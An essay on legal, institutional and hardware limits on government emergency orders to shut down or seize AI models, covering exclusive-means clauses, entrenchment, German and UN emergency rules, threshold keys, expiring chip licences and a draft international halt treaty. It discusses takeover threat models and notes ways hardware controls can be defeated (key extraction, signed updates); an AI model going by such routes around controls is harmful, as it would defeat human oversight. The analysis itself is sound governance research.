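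In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders, if it suspected that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The Justice Department argued that the statute authorising military force after the September 11 attacks also authorised surveillance of the enemy, and so permitted the programme. It also argued that if the 1978 law did forbid the programme, that law was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's powers as commander-in-chief.

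The argument from the 2001 authorisation was a clear case of substitution. Under it, a general statute that never mentions wiretaps would displace a specific one that addressed wartime and allowed 15 days of wiretapping without a warrant. It is hard to believe members of Congress thought they were voting for that.

The clause had some effect inside the government. In 2004 Justice Department lawyers refused to certify part of the programme as lawful. Bush renewed it without their certification, then changed it when senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. In January 2007 the administration moved the programme under the surveillance court. Nobody was prosecuted for the surveillance. Two trial judges ruled against it, but appeals courts threw out both cases on other grounds, one because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had listened to them.

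Congress tightened the clause in 2008, so that another statute can authorise electronic surveillance only if it does so expressly. The same law barred lawsuits against the telephone companies that had helped.

An AI clause should copy the 2008 wording and name the laws it displaces, starting with the export control law and the emergency economic law. It would probably restrain public shutdown orders better than the 1978 clause restrained secret wiretaps, because a developer whose model goes offline knows about it, has a strong reason to object and can show a judge the order. Under Justice Jackson's scheme from the steel case, a president who bypassed the clause would also be acting where his power is weakest. To make refusal less risky, the law could bar penalties against a company that ignores an order issued under the wrong statute.

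A secret takeover is much closer to the surveillance case. The developer might cooperate, as the telephone companies did, and nobody else would know enough to sue. Here the law could make the company and its managers liable for helping with an order that lacks the proper authority. The chance that Congress would later pardon them would weaken that threat, but managers could not be sure of it.

A badly drafted trigger also does more harm when the law containing it is the only power the government can use. If H.R. 9917 had been the only lawful way to withdraw a model in June, the government probably could not have acted on Amazon's jailbreak, however serious it was. Supporters of the bill who want to stop the government from using export controls instead would therefore need to widen the bill's list of incidents, at least for a first order lasting a few days. Otherwise, officials who believed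 the danger was real would have to either wait for the harm or break the law.

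## Can the limits be put beyond the reach of the government they bind?

An exclusive-means clause is an ordinary law, so the next Congress could repeal it with ordinary votes. Lawmakers who want a limit to last longer can put it in a constitution, entrust it to a body the government doesn't control, or build it into the machines. A government with enough allies, or with physical possession of the machines, can still get past each of these safeguards, but each one increases the number of people whose help it needs.

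### Binding the next legislature

By tradition, a legislature in Britain or the United States cannot bind its successors, and when two statutes conflict, the later one applies. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, give an example from Ohio, whose legislature had "permanently established" Canfield as a county seat. A later legislature moved the seat, and in 1879 the Supreme Court held that the earlier promise had no force.

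Suppose Congress limited shutdown orders to 30 days and required a two-thirds majority to repeal the limit. Under the traditional rule, a simple majority could repeal both the limit and the two-thirds requirement, and a president who wanted fewer restrictions would sign the repeal. The Senate's filibuster offers some protection, but a majority of senators can change that rule too.

Britain tried this kind of entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to agree to most early elections. In autumn 2019 the Commons refused Boris Johnson an early election three times under that Act. He then introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the Act, and it became law within days. The bill needed only a simple majority, though 438 of the 650 MPs, slightly more than two-thirds, voted for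 it.

Posner and Vermeule think the traditional rule against entrenchment should be abandoned. Legislatures already shape the future through sunset clauses and new agencies, and they see entrenchment as no more objectionable in principle. Entrenchment would also let a government make believable promises. For example, a lender might charge less interest if a future government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Similarly, a legislature might be more willing to grant a power to shut down AI if it knew the limits on that power would last, which would ease the commitment problem.

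They also deal with a loophole. If a law requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the 30-day limit, a later simple majority could repeal that requirement and then the limit. A second clause protecting the first could be repealed in the same way. The solution is a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the limit or the clause itself.

A later majority might still evade the clause without repealing anything. In Posner and Vermeule's example, a legislature that cannot repeal a ban on bicycles in a park closes the park and reopens it as a "recreational area". They reply that courts deal with evasion all the time, for instance in tax cases. Courts do, but a tax evader can't write new definitions into the law, as a legislature can. Posner and Vermeule also take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes against later legislatures. If courts didn't, nobody could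 stop a majority from acting illegally in an emergency.

Several law professors replied to the proposal, including Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. One objection is that the US Constitution already has a procedure for making lasting rules. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and a bare majority that could entrench its own statutes would get much the same benefit without that level of support. Another objection is that the first party to win a majority could lock in whatever it liked. It might entrench an unlimited shutdown power, which opponents would then need a two-thirds vote to remove.

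Requiring the same supermajority to pass an entrenched law as to repeal it would answer much of the second objection. But AI law is poorly suited to entrenchment for now, because legislators are still learning what to write. The trigger in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably not have covered the June jailbreak, and the British amendment in the Lords refers to the wrong subsection. Entrenching either text would have made its mistake hard to correct. A short list of procedural rules, such as a maximum length for orders and a right to a hearing, would stay useful longer than a definition of a dangerous model.

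### Germany's emergency constitution

In 1968, West Germany added detailed emergency rules to its constitution, the *Basic Law* (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection). Several of them close gaps that had helped to destroy the Weimar Republic. The rules apply in a "state of defence", when an armed attack on the country has begun or is imminent.

The president cannot declare a state of defence alone, as the Weimar president could invoke Article 48. The government must ask the Bundestag, the lower house, which must approve by two-thirds of the votes cast, including at least half its members. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must also consent. If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a Joint Committee drawn from both chambers can decide, again by two-thirds. If an attack makes even that impossible, the law treats the state of defence as having begun with the attack,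 so a justified response doesn't have to wait for a vote.

Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence. The Weimar constitution had no such rule when Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in 1930. The Joint Committee can pass laws in parliament's place, but it cannot amend or suspend the constitution, and its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can repeal those laws at any time.

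Nobody may impair the status or work of the Federal Constitutional Court, and the Joint Committee may change the law that governs the court only as far as the court agrees is necessary to keep it functioning. Emergency legislation can extend the time that police may hold someone before a judge rules, but only to at most four days.

The state of defence has no fixed end date, however. The constitution requires it to end without delay once the conditions for it are gone, but ending it takes a vote. If the Bundestag's term would expire during a state of defence, the term is extended until six months after the state of defence ends, so a majority that expected to lose the next election would have a reason to prolong it. Declaring a state of defence takes a two-thirds vote, which makes this less likely, though Hungary's government had a majority of that size.

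Germany has never declared a state of defence, so the design is untested. It also wouldn't apply to most AI emergencies, since using a model to steal passwords is not an armed attack. Germany would have to use ordinary or European law to order such a model withdrawn, just as it used an ordinary law on infectious diseases to impose pandemic restrictions.

Until December 2024, an ordinary statute set the size of Germany's constitutional court and the length of its judges' terms, so a simple majority could have changed them. After watching governments in Hungary and Poland remake their courts, the Bundestag moved the 16 seats, the 12-year terms and the retirement age of 68 into the constitution, according to Reuters. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* reports that the amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers and that 600 of the Bundestag's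 733 members voted for it. But the two-thirds majority needed to elect a judge stayed in the ordinary statute, and ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite* had criticised an early draft for leaving it out. A future government could change the election rule by simple majority and then fill vacancies with its supporters.

The other amendment loosened an entrenched limit. Germany's "debt brake" restricts government borrowing, and by early 2025 fears about European security had created pressure to spend far more on defence. Noerr's *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* reports that after the election of 23 February, the two parties negotiating a coalition agreed on 4 March to relax the limit. They used the outgoing Bundestag because parties that might have blocked the change would hold more than a third of the new one. Opponents asked the Federal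 Constitutional Court to stop the vote, but it refused. Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports that the amendment passed with 512 votes on 18 March and that the Bundesrat agreed three days later.

The higher spending may well have been wise, but the episode shows that requiring a supermajority may not protect a limit in an emergency. The fear that makes a government want to escape a limit can also produce the votes to remove it, which in this case took about two weeks. Entrenchment works better when the main parties disagree about the danger.

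### Agencies the president can dismiss

A legislature that can't bind itself can give the decision to someone else. According to Levinson (2011), this works as a commitment only if the new decision-makers keep wanting roughly what the legislators wanted and keep their authority longer than the legislators do.

American independent agencies were supposed to meet the second condition through fixed terms. A president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, for instance, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of the commission's members anyway. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that he wrote in his letters that he was dismissing them because their service was inconsistent with his administration's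 priorities.

One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, took her case to the Supreme Court and lost six to three on 29 June 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority overruled the 1935 decision. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must be free to dismiss the people who exercise that power.

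An order to shut down a developer's model fits that description closely. The fixed and staggered terms in Rasser's proposal for an AI security agency would therefore give its leaders little protection. If they refused to find that a model was dangerous, the president could replace them, though permanent successors would need the Senate's consent.

On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection from removal. Trump had tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements about mortgages (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were the Federal Reserve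 and the ordinary federal courts (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). This weakens Elster's argument that separation of powers can partly bind a government, at least where the separate body is an American agency.

Congress can still control how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three from the president's party. An order lapses after a week unless four members vote to extend it. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three can't extend the order. If the order continued until the commission voted to end it, the same dismissals would help the president keep it in force.

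This arrangement has weak points. The president might nominate members who belong to the other party but agree with him, though the Senate could reject them. A court might extend the *Slaughter* reasoning to rules about party balance. An accidental vacancy could cause a justified order to lapse.

The early court hearing proposed above is a more secure check than a new agency because federal judges have life tenure. The technical team proposed for Congress could give the judges evidence, but it probably could not lift an order itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law.

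In Britain, by contrast, Parliament could create a regulator whose members no minister can dismiss, but a government with a majority could later abolish it. Independence also does not help meet Levinson's first condition, because an official with a secure job may still fear the blame for ending a shutdown too early.

### Why would a government obey a judge?

Giving the decision to a judge leaves open who will enforce it, since a judge has no soldiers. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast offers an answer that doesn't depend on an outside enforcer. He treats policing officials as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can survive the resistance of one group but not of most groups together. Anyone who resists alone is likely to fail and suffer for it, so people resist only if they expect others to join in.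 A ruler can exploit this by abusing one group and leaving the rest comfortable.

Limits hold when they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect them because they would lose more than they gained by breaching them. Citizens and other officials must therefore agree on what counts as a breach, and each must expect enough of the others to act on it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, add that the punishment can be as simple as withdrawing cooperation or damaging someone's reputation. People can coordinate on punishment only if they share a public, clear and stable test of what deserves it.

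For an AI order, the cooperation that matters comes from a fairly small group. It includes the developer's engineers, data-centre staff, the civil servants who draft the order and the police who would enforce it. Suppose five of them receive an order that may be unlawful, and the order fails if at least four refuse. Someone who joins a successful refusal gains 1, someone who refuses and fails loses 3, and someone who complies gets 0. If *q* is the chance that at least three of the other four will refuse, refusing is worthwhile when

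*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 0.75.

Now suppose the order has an expiry date, and each person independently has a 98% chance of recognising that it has passed. Someone who sees the breach can be 99.8% sure that at least three others see it too, so refusal can succeed. If the law only requires the order to be "proportionate", each person might have a 60% chance of seeing a breach, and someone who sees one can be only 48% sure that at least three others do. Nobody then refuses, even those who are certain that the order is unlawful. These invented numbers illustrate how a vague rule can fail even when most people privately think the government has broken it. An expiry date doesn't guarantee resistance, because each person may still comply if they expect the others to.

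Dates and vote counts are bright lines, rules that leave little room to argue about whether someone has crossed them. South Korea's 151-vote rule for ending martial law was one. The war powers deadline is less clear because it depends on the meaning of "hostilities". Even a number can stop being a bright line if the government's allies control its definition, as the House majority did with calendar days. A public certificate that an order has expired, suggested earlier for legislatures, would help because everyone would learn of the expiry at the same time and know that everyone else had too.

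Bright-line rules are crude because a 30-day limit is the same for a flaw that takes a week to fix as for one that takes a year. Vague standards such as proportionality can be adapted better to the facts. They suit a judge who can hear evidence, but not an engineer who has to decide tonight whether to follow an instruction. A good law would use dates and votes for the limits that people must act on at once, and leave the vague standards to the court.

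Weingast's theory can explain a constitution's survival afterwards more easily than it can predict it. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of all democratic constitutions adopted since 1789 fail within 16 years. The theory also fits the early United States reasonably well. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that the country's constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. But if a limit fails, one can always say that citizens had not coordinated well enough, and the cross-country studies of emergency powers don't compare fixed dates with vague standards.

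*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics as well as help citizens coordinate. People accept losing an election if they won't lose everything. Exclusive control of very powerful AI would raise those stakes and, if the coup argument is right, leave fewer people whose refusal could stop a breach. Limits on takeovers may therefore fail under conditions where limits on ordinary shutdowns would hold.

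### Promises without an outside enforcer

How well a promise holds depends heavily on who can enforce it, as one company's pledge shows. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Because the company had written the pledge itself, it could change it. On 24 February 2026 a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the original commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

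The change makes business sense. A pause does little harm to a company that is far ahead or whose models are still weak, but a great deal to one that a rival would overtake. A safety-minded company could also argue that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. But these circumstances were foreseeable in 2023, and they are the ones in which the pledge would have mattered. Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to criticise but no way to make the company stop.

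The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. None of these commitments limits what the government may order a company to do. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

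Promises like these can still have some effect. Levinson points out that reputation and repeated dealings can sustain agreements that no court enforces, because a party that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. The companies will need the government's goodwill for years, and an outside auditor might make a breach harder to hide. A company that lied about its controls could also face a consumer protection case.

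Those pressures act mainly on the companies, which are the weaker side. After June, the government has to worry about its reputation with investors and foreign customers, but a company that depends on its permission cannot easily punish it for breaking a promise. A government's promise to use emergency powers sparingly should therefore be given little weight unless it gives someone else the means to object. A statute can give a company grounds to sue, and a technical system can go further by blocking an action unless another party consents.

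### Three keys out of five

Organisations already use multi-party authorisation for actions they consider too dangerous to leave to one person. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present for many tasks involving nuclear weapons. Several developers, including Anthropic, have said they require more than one employee to approve access to model weights. This guards against theft by a single employee, but the employees who give approval all answer to the same company.

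A cryptographic method called secret sharing can split a key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two do not. Suppose the secret is 7. Choose a curve that passes through 7 when *x* = 0, such as

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²,

and give the holders its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can work out the curve and read off the 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret. Since anyone who sees the rebuilt key could keep a copy, it is safer to use a related method, threshold signing, where each holder approves the action separately and nobody ever assembles the whole key.

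How safe would a three-of-five scheme be? Suppose the government, or anyone else who wants to misuse the system, can capture each holder with probability 0.2, whether by threats, bribery or persuasion. Misuse becomes possible if at least three are captured:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Suppose also that each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1. A justified action fails if at least three are missing:

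10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009.

The same calculation for other thresholds shows the trade-off between the two errors.

| Keys needed | Misuse possible | Justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders lowers the chance of both misuse and failure compared with a single holder, which few legal safeguards manage. But the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, and in a crisis they may not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one event, such as a wave of public fear, captures all five, and that otherwise each is captured independently at a rate that keeps the individual risk at 0.2. The chance of misuse then rises from 5.8% to about 11%. A 5% chance that a cyberattack cuts off all five would raise the chance of failure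 from 0.9% to about 5%, even if each holder were still unavailable only 10% of the time.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, uses a master key to authenticate the top level of the domain name system. Volunteers from around the world normally have to attend in person before its staff can use the key. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling, so some sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff in tamper-evident bags, and the staff carried out the procedure while the volunteers watched by video. The solution was sensible and ICANN was open about it, but that day the requirement for the volunteers' consent depended much more on ICANN's honesty.

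Who holds the keys therefore matters more than how many there are. If the Homeland Security Secretary and the two officials the Secretary must consult under H.R. 9917 each held a key, the president would in effect control all three. A better group might include a judge, an outside technical expert and someone from the developer. Legislators would add independence, but American law might not let them veto an executive action directly.

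The number of keys required should also depend on the action. A temporary stop should need few, because delay is dangerous and the order can expire. Copying a model's weights or running a seized model should need more, because nobody can reliably undo these actions. Cryptographic keys are also better at preventing them than at preventing a shutdown. Anyone who controls a data centre can switch off the power without a key, so key holders cannot physically prevent an unjustified shutdown. But if the weights are encrypted and the keys are held elsewhere, a government that seizes the servers may not be able to use the model. This protection is weakest while the model is running, because the chips must then have the weights in usable form.

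### Expiring licences and guarantees in hardware

Some researchers want to build limits into AI chips by requiring each chip to hold a digital licence that expires. The manufacturer would give each chip an identity and a way to check the licensing authority's signature. The authority would then sign a licence for that chip to do a certain amount of computing. A secure counter would track the chip's use, and when the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained a new licence. Counting use avoids having to trust the clock in a machine with no internet connection.

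Much of the underlying technology exists. Modern chips can check that their software carries the manufacturer's signature, and some of Nvidia's AI chips can encrypt data while processing it and provide evidence of what software they are running. Manufacturers have also sold processors with features that a customer must pay to activate. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, described licensing for AI chips, but no major manufacturer is known to sell AI chips that need periodic government permission to run. Nvidia has publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could use them.

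An expiring licence resembles a sunset clause, but it restrains the chip's owner instead of the government, because the chip stops working if officials do nothing. One official with the signing key could shut down every licensed developer by refusing renewals, while the government's own chips continued to run. Under the coup argument, that would be a takeover power. To limit the government, the law would have to require several independent signatures to refuse a renewal as well as to grant one, and put the government's chips under the same system.

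The opposite default would suit a shutdown order better. The chips would run unless they received a stop instruction signed by enough key holders, and each instruction would expire after, say, 14 days. Officials who wanted a longer stop would have to persuade the holders again. The officials could still cut the power or send police, but everybody would see that they had gone outside the authorised system. The expiry would be the sort of bright line that should work well under Weingast's theory.

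A more ambitious proposal, hardware-enabled guarantees, would use a secure processor, on the chip or attached to it, to check what the chip was doing and enforce agreed rules. The processor might keep the chip out of any training run above a certain size that lacked approval, or prove to an inspector that a model was running with its safeguards on, without revealing the model. These designs could enforce limits on governments as well as companies. They are still research proposals and early prototypes, and nobody has shown that one can withstand a determined state with years of physical access.

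Limits enforced by a chip may not be beyond a government's reach. In 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current server processors. A government can also pressure the manufacturer. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would bypass the limit on password guesses on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to get into the phone. Whoever can sign an update to a chip's software can change the rules the chip enforces, so the update key would need several holders too.

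Even an imperfect system could make a takeover slower and harder to conceal, giving judges, legislators and employees time to react. But it would protect only the machines that contained it. If governments required the hardware next year, developers would still have data centres full of older chips for several years, and the law would have to set the limits on any emergency order in that period.

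## What would bind an intervention carried out by several states?

If one country halted AI development, developers elsewhere might take the lead, so some researchers want governments to stop development together. Rival governments have good reason to watch each other closely, which could expose abuses that domestic courts and legislators miss. But a joint halt also moves the decision further from voters, and under the most detailed draft agreement, the two leading members could block any finding against themselves.

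### Why one country might not be enough

A developer that controls every copy of a faulty model can withdraw it without foreign help, but stopping progress towards more powerful models requires other countries to cooperate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

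They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task. They want a halt that could last decades because they doubt anyone will soon learn to make superintelligence safe. Someone who only wants time to fix a particular flaw might accept six months.

When states intervene jointly, voters are less able to hold the decision-makers accountable. American voters can punish a president who shuts down a model for bad reasons. Under a joint halt, they could replace only one of the governments in charge, and voters in most other countries could replace none of them.

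### A council of two

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. On the draft's assumptions, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching the ban with an undeclared cluster would take

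10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus and appoint the director-general of a technical body, whose decisions either country could veto. A run that needed approval would also need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either country could stop such a run anywhere in the coalition. It seems that either could also veto an order from the technical body to pause a run on its own territory.

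The thresholds would have to change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If the draft's restrictions on research did nothing to slow this, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² within about four years to keep out the same models. The director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This is a good approval rule because it lets one official act fast but requires two rivals to agree before the change becomes lasting.

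Other members would have much less say. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect for everyone once the council agreed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also leaves the power to modify the agreement with the council's members. The United States and China could therefore replace a text that the French parliament had already ratified.

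Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that fewer governments can respond faster. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all the parties would set overall policy and elect the council. That would give smaller countries a vote, though the halt would still depend on the two countries that lead in AI.

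### Inspections and air strikes

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. They would depend on their intelligence services, inspectors at declared facilities, and whistleblowers to catch each other cheating. Every member would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

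The draft's strongest power is the "Protective Action", which can mean sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing chips, or bombing a data centre. A single state could take such action against members or non-members without the council's consent. It would need credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to try. The draft presumes that aim whenever an unauthorised training run exceeds the limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a country that repeated that run without permission would be presumed to be seeking superintelligence, even if its model was no better than existing ones.

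The intervention must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must also be a last resort after steps such as sanctions. The attacking state must publish what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the intervention to change a regime. As written, these rules require more disclosure than the US government offered in June 2026.

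The review after an intervention is much weaker. The council would judge whether the action had been necessary and proportionate, but the draft doesn't bar a member from judging its own case. Since the council needs consensus, it could condemn the United States or China only if that country voted to condemn itself. The review would therefore probably not restrain the two states most able to attack, though it could restrain a smaller member.

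Countries outside the treaty would have no reason to accept any of this. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Most international lawyers doubt that this right covers a strike against a danger that may be years away, and a treaty's members can't give up another country's rights.

### Could governments misuse the halt at home?

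Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of AI researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers and transparency as domestic safeguards but leave most details to national governments. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely fairly soon, because otherwise a country would be accepting new surveillance powers now to avoid a remote danger.

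The foreign inspectors may be a better safeguard than anything in domestic law. If an American president secretly trained a model to help him keep power, Chinese inspectors at the data centre would have every reason to expose him, and he couldn't dismiss them. This answers part of the coup argument. However, the draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, and such a project would most likely be in an army's data centres. The inspectors would also mainly be looking for forbidden training, so a leader who replaced officials with existing models might not break any rule in the agreement.

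### Getting out

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, such as a record of solving safety problems over several years, but they do not settle on any and include none in the agreement's articles.

A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. So if voters elected a government opposed to the halt, their country could leave the agreement but would not escape the halt. These conditions matter because a country could otherwise build up its chip industry as a member and then leave to race ahead. But they also mean that withdrawal gives little protection against a halt that has gone on too long.

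*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares conditions under which governments might relax such limits, including an absence of AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI development project. The paper's closest precedent is START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. START had a 15-year term that could be extended five years at a time, and either side could leave on six months' notice. Its last successor, New START, expired in February 2026 before the United States and Russia had agreed on a replacement. A fixed term makes governments reconsider an agreement, but they still need a rule for what happens if they can't agree.

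### Three months at a time

The International Health Regulations set a much shorter limit. The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, and can then issue temporary recommendations to governments. These expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

The limit has been easy to satisfy. The recommendations on Covid lasted from January 2020 to May 2023. The WHO was still renewing its 2014 recommendations on polio in 2025, even though the regulations say that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. The organisation seems to restart the count each time it finds that the emergency continues. The expert committee can't stop a declaration either. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency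 over mpox after nine members had opposed it and six had supported it.

The WHO's Director-General both issues and renews its emergency recommendations, but this matters less than it would if they were binding. In January 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, and most governments imposed them anyway. A binding AI halt would need a stricter rule for renewal.

### Who benefits from a veto?

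The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. The effect of an end date therefore depends on which of them want the measure to continue.

The Council's sanctions on North Korea show both effects. They have no end date, so Russia can't lift them without US agreement. But the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions needed its mandate renewed every year. In March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it, but Russia vetoed the resolution and the panel closed. The sanctions remained, but the UN lost its main independent source of reports on who was breaking them.

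The Council used a third option for Iran in 2015, when it lifted its nuclear sanctions as part of a deal between Iran and six other countries. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke its promises, so the Council's resolution included a "snapback". Any state in the deal could report significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to pass a new resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing the new resolution.

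Britain, France and Germany reported Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to veto it. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also got four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, when the 30 days ran out.

| Rule | What one permanent member can do alone | Example |
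|---|---|---|
| No end date | Keep the measure in force | Sanctions on North Korea |
| End date with a renewal vote | End the measure | Expert panel on North Korea, 2024 |
| Snapback, if a state in the deal reports a breach | Bring back a measure the Council has lifted | Sanctions on Iran, 2025 |

The snapback had two weaknesses. First, the power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the three European governments had to start the 30-day process by mid-September or lose it. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks, but Iran didn't do so to their satisfaction. An expiry date can push governments into using a power they might have preferred to keep in reserve. Second, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, arguing that the Europeans had not followed the deal's own procedure for disputes. China's refusal mattered a good deal because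 it buys most of Iran's oil exports.

Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the halt formally in force against the other's wishes, because ending it would take an amendment that both accept. If the halt instead had an end date and a renewal vote, either could end it by refusing to renew it. A snapback would suit the period when governments begin to relax the halt. They could raise the training limit for a year and let certain states restore the old one by reporting a breach. Cautious governments might then agree to relax the halt sooner. But restoring the limit would not remove a dangerous model trained in the meantime.

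### Rights that no emergency suspends

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government must immediately tell the other parties to the treaty, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain protections, including the rights to life and freedom of thought and the bans on torture and slavery.

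Governments often skip the notice. In the pandemic's first year roughly two dozen sent one, far fewer than had declared emergencies. Some had no need to, because the Covenant already permits limits on movement to protect public health. A government that announces a suspension can still go further than the situation requires. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant can criticise a government for this but can't overrule it, so enforcement depends mostly on courts and voters at home.

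Still, a list of forbidden acts is easier to check than a test of necessity. An AI agreement could forbid all members from punishing a whistleblower, copying a seized model for their own use, or turning a closed model against their own citizens in any emergency. Foreign inspectors could look for the copying, but they would have more trouble detecting the other two acts, which can happen far from any data centre.

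### China's emergency planning

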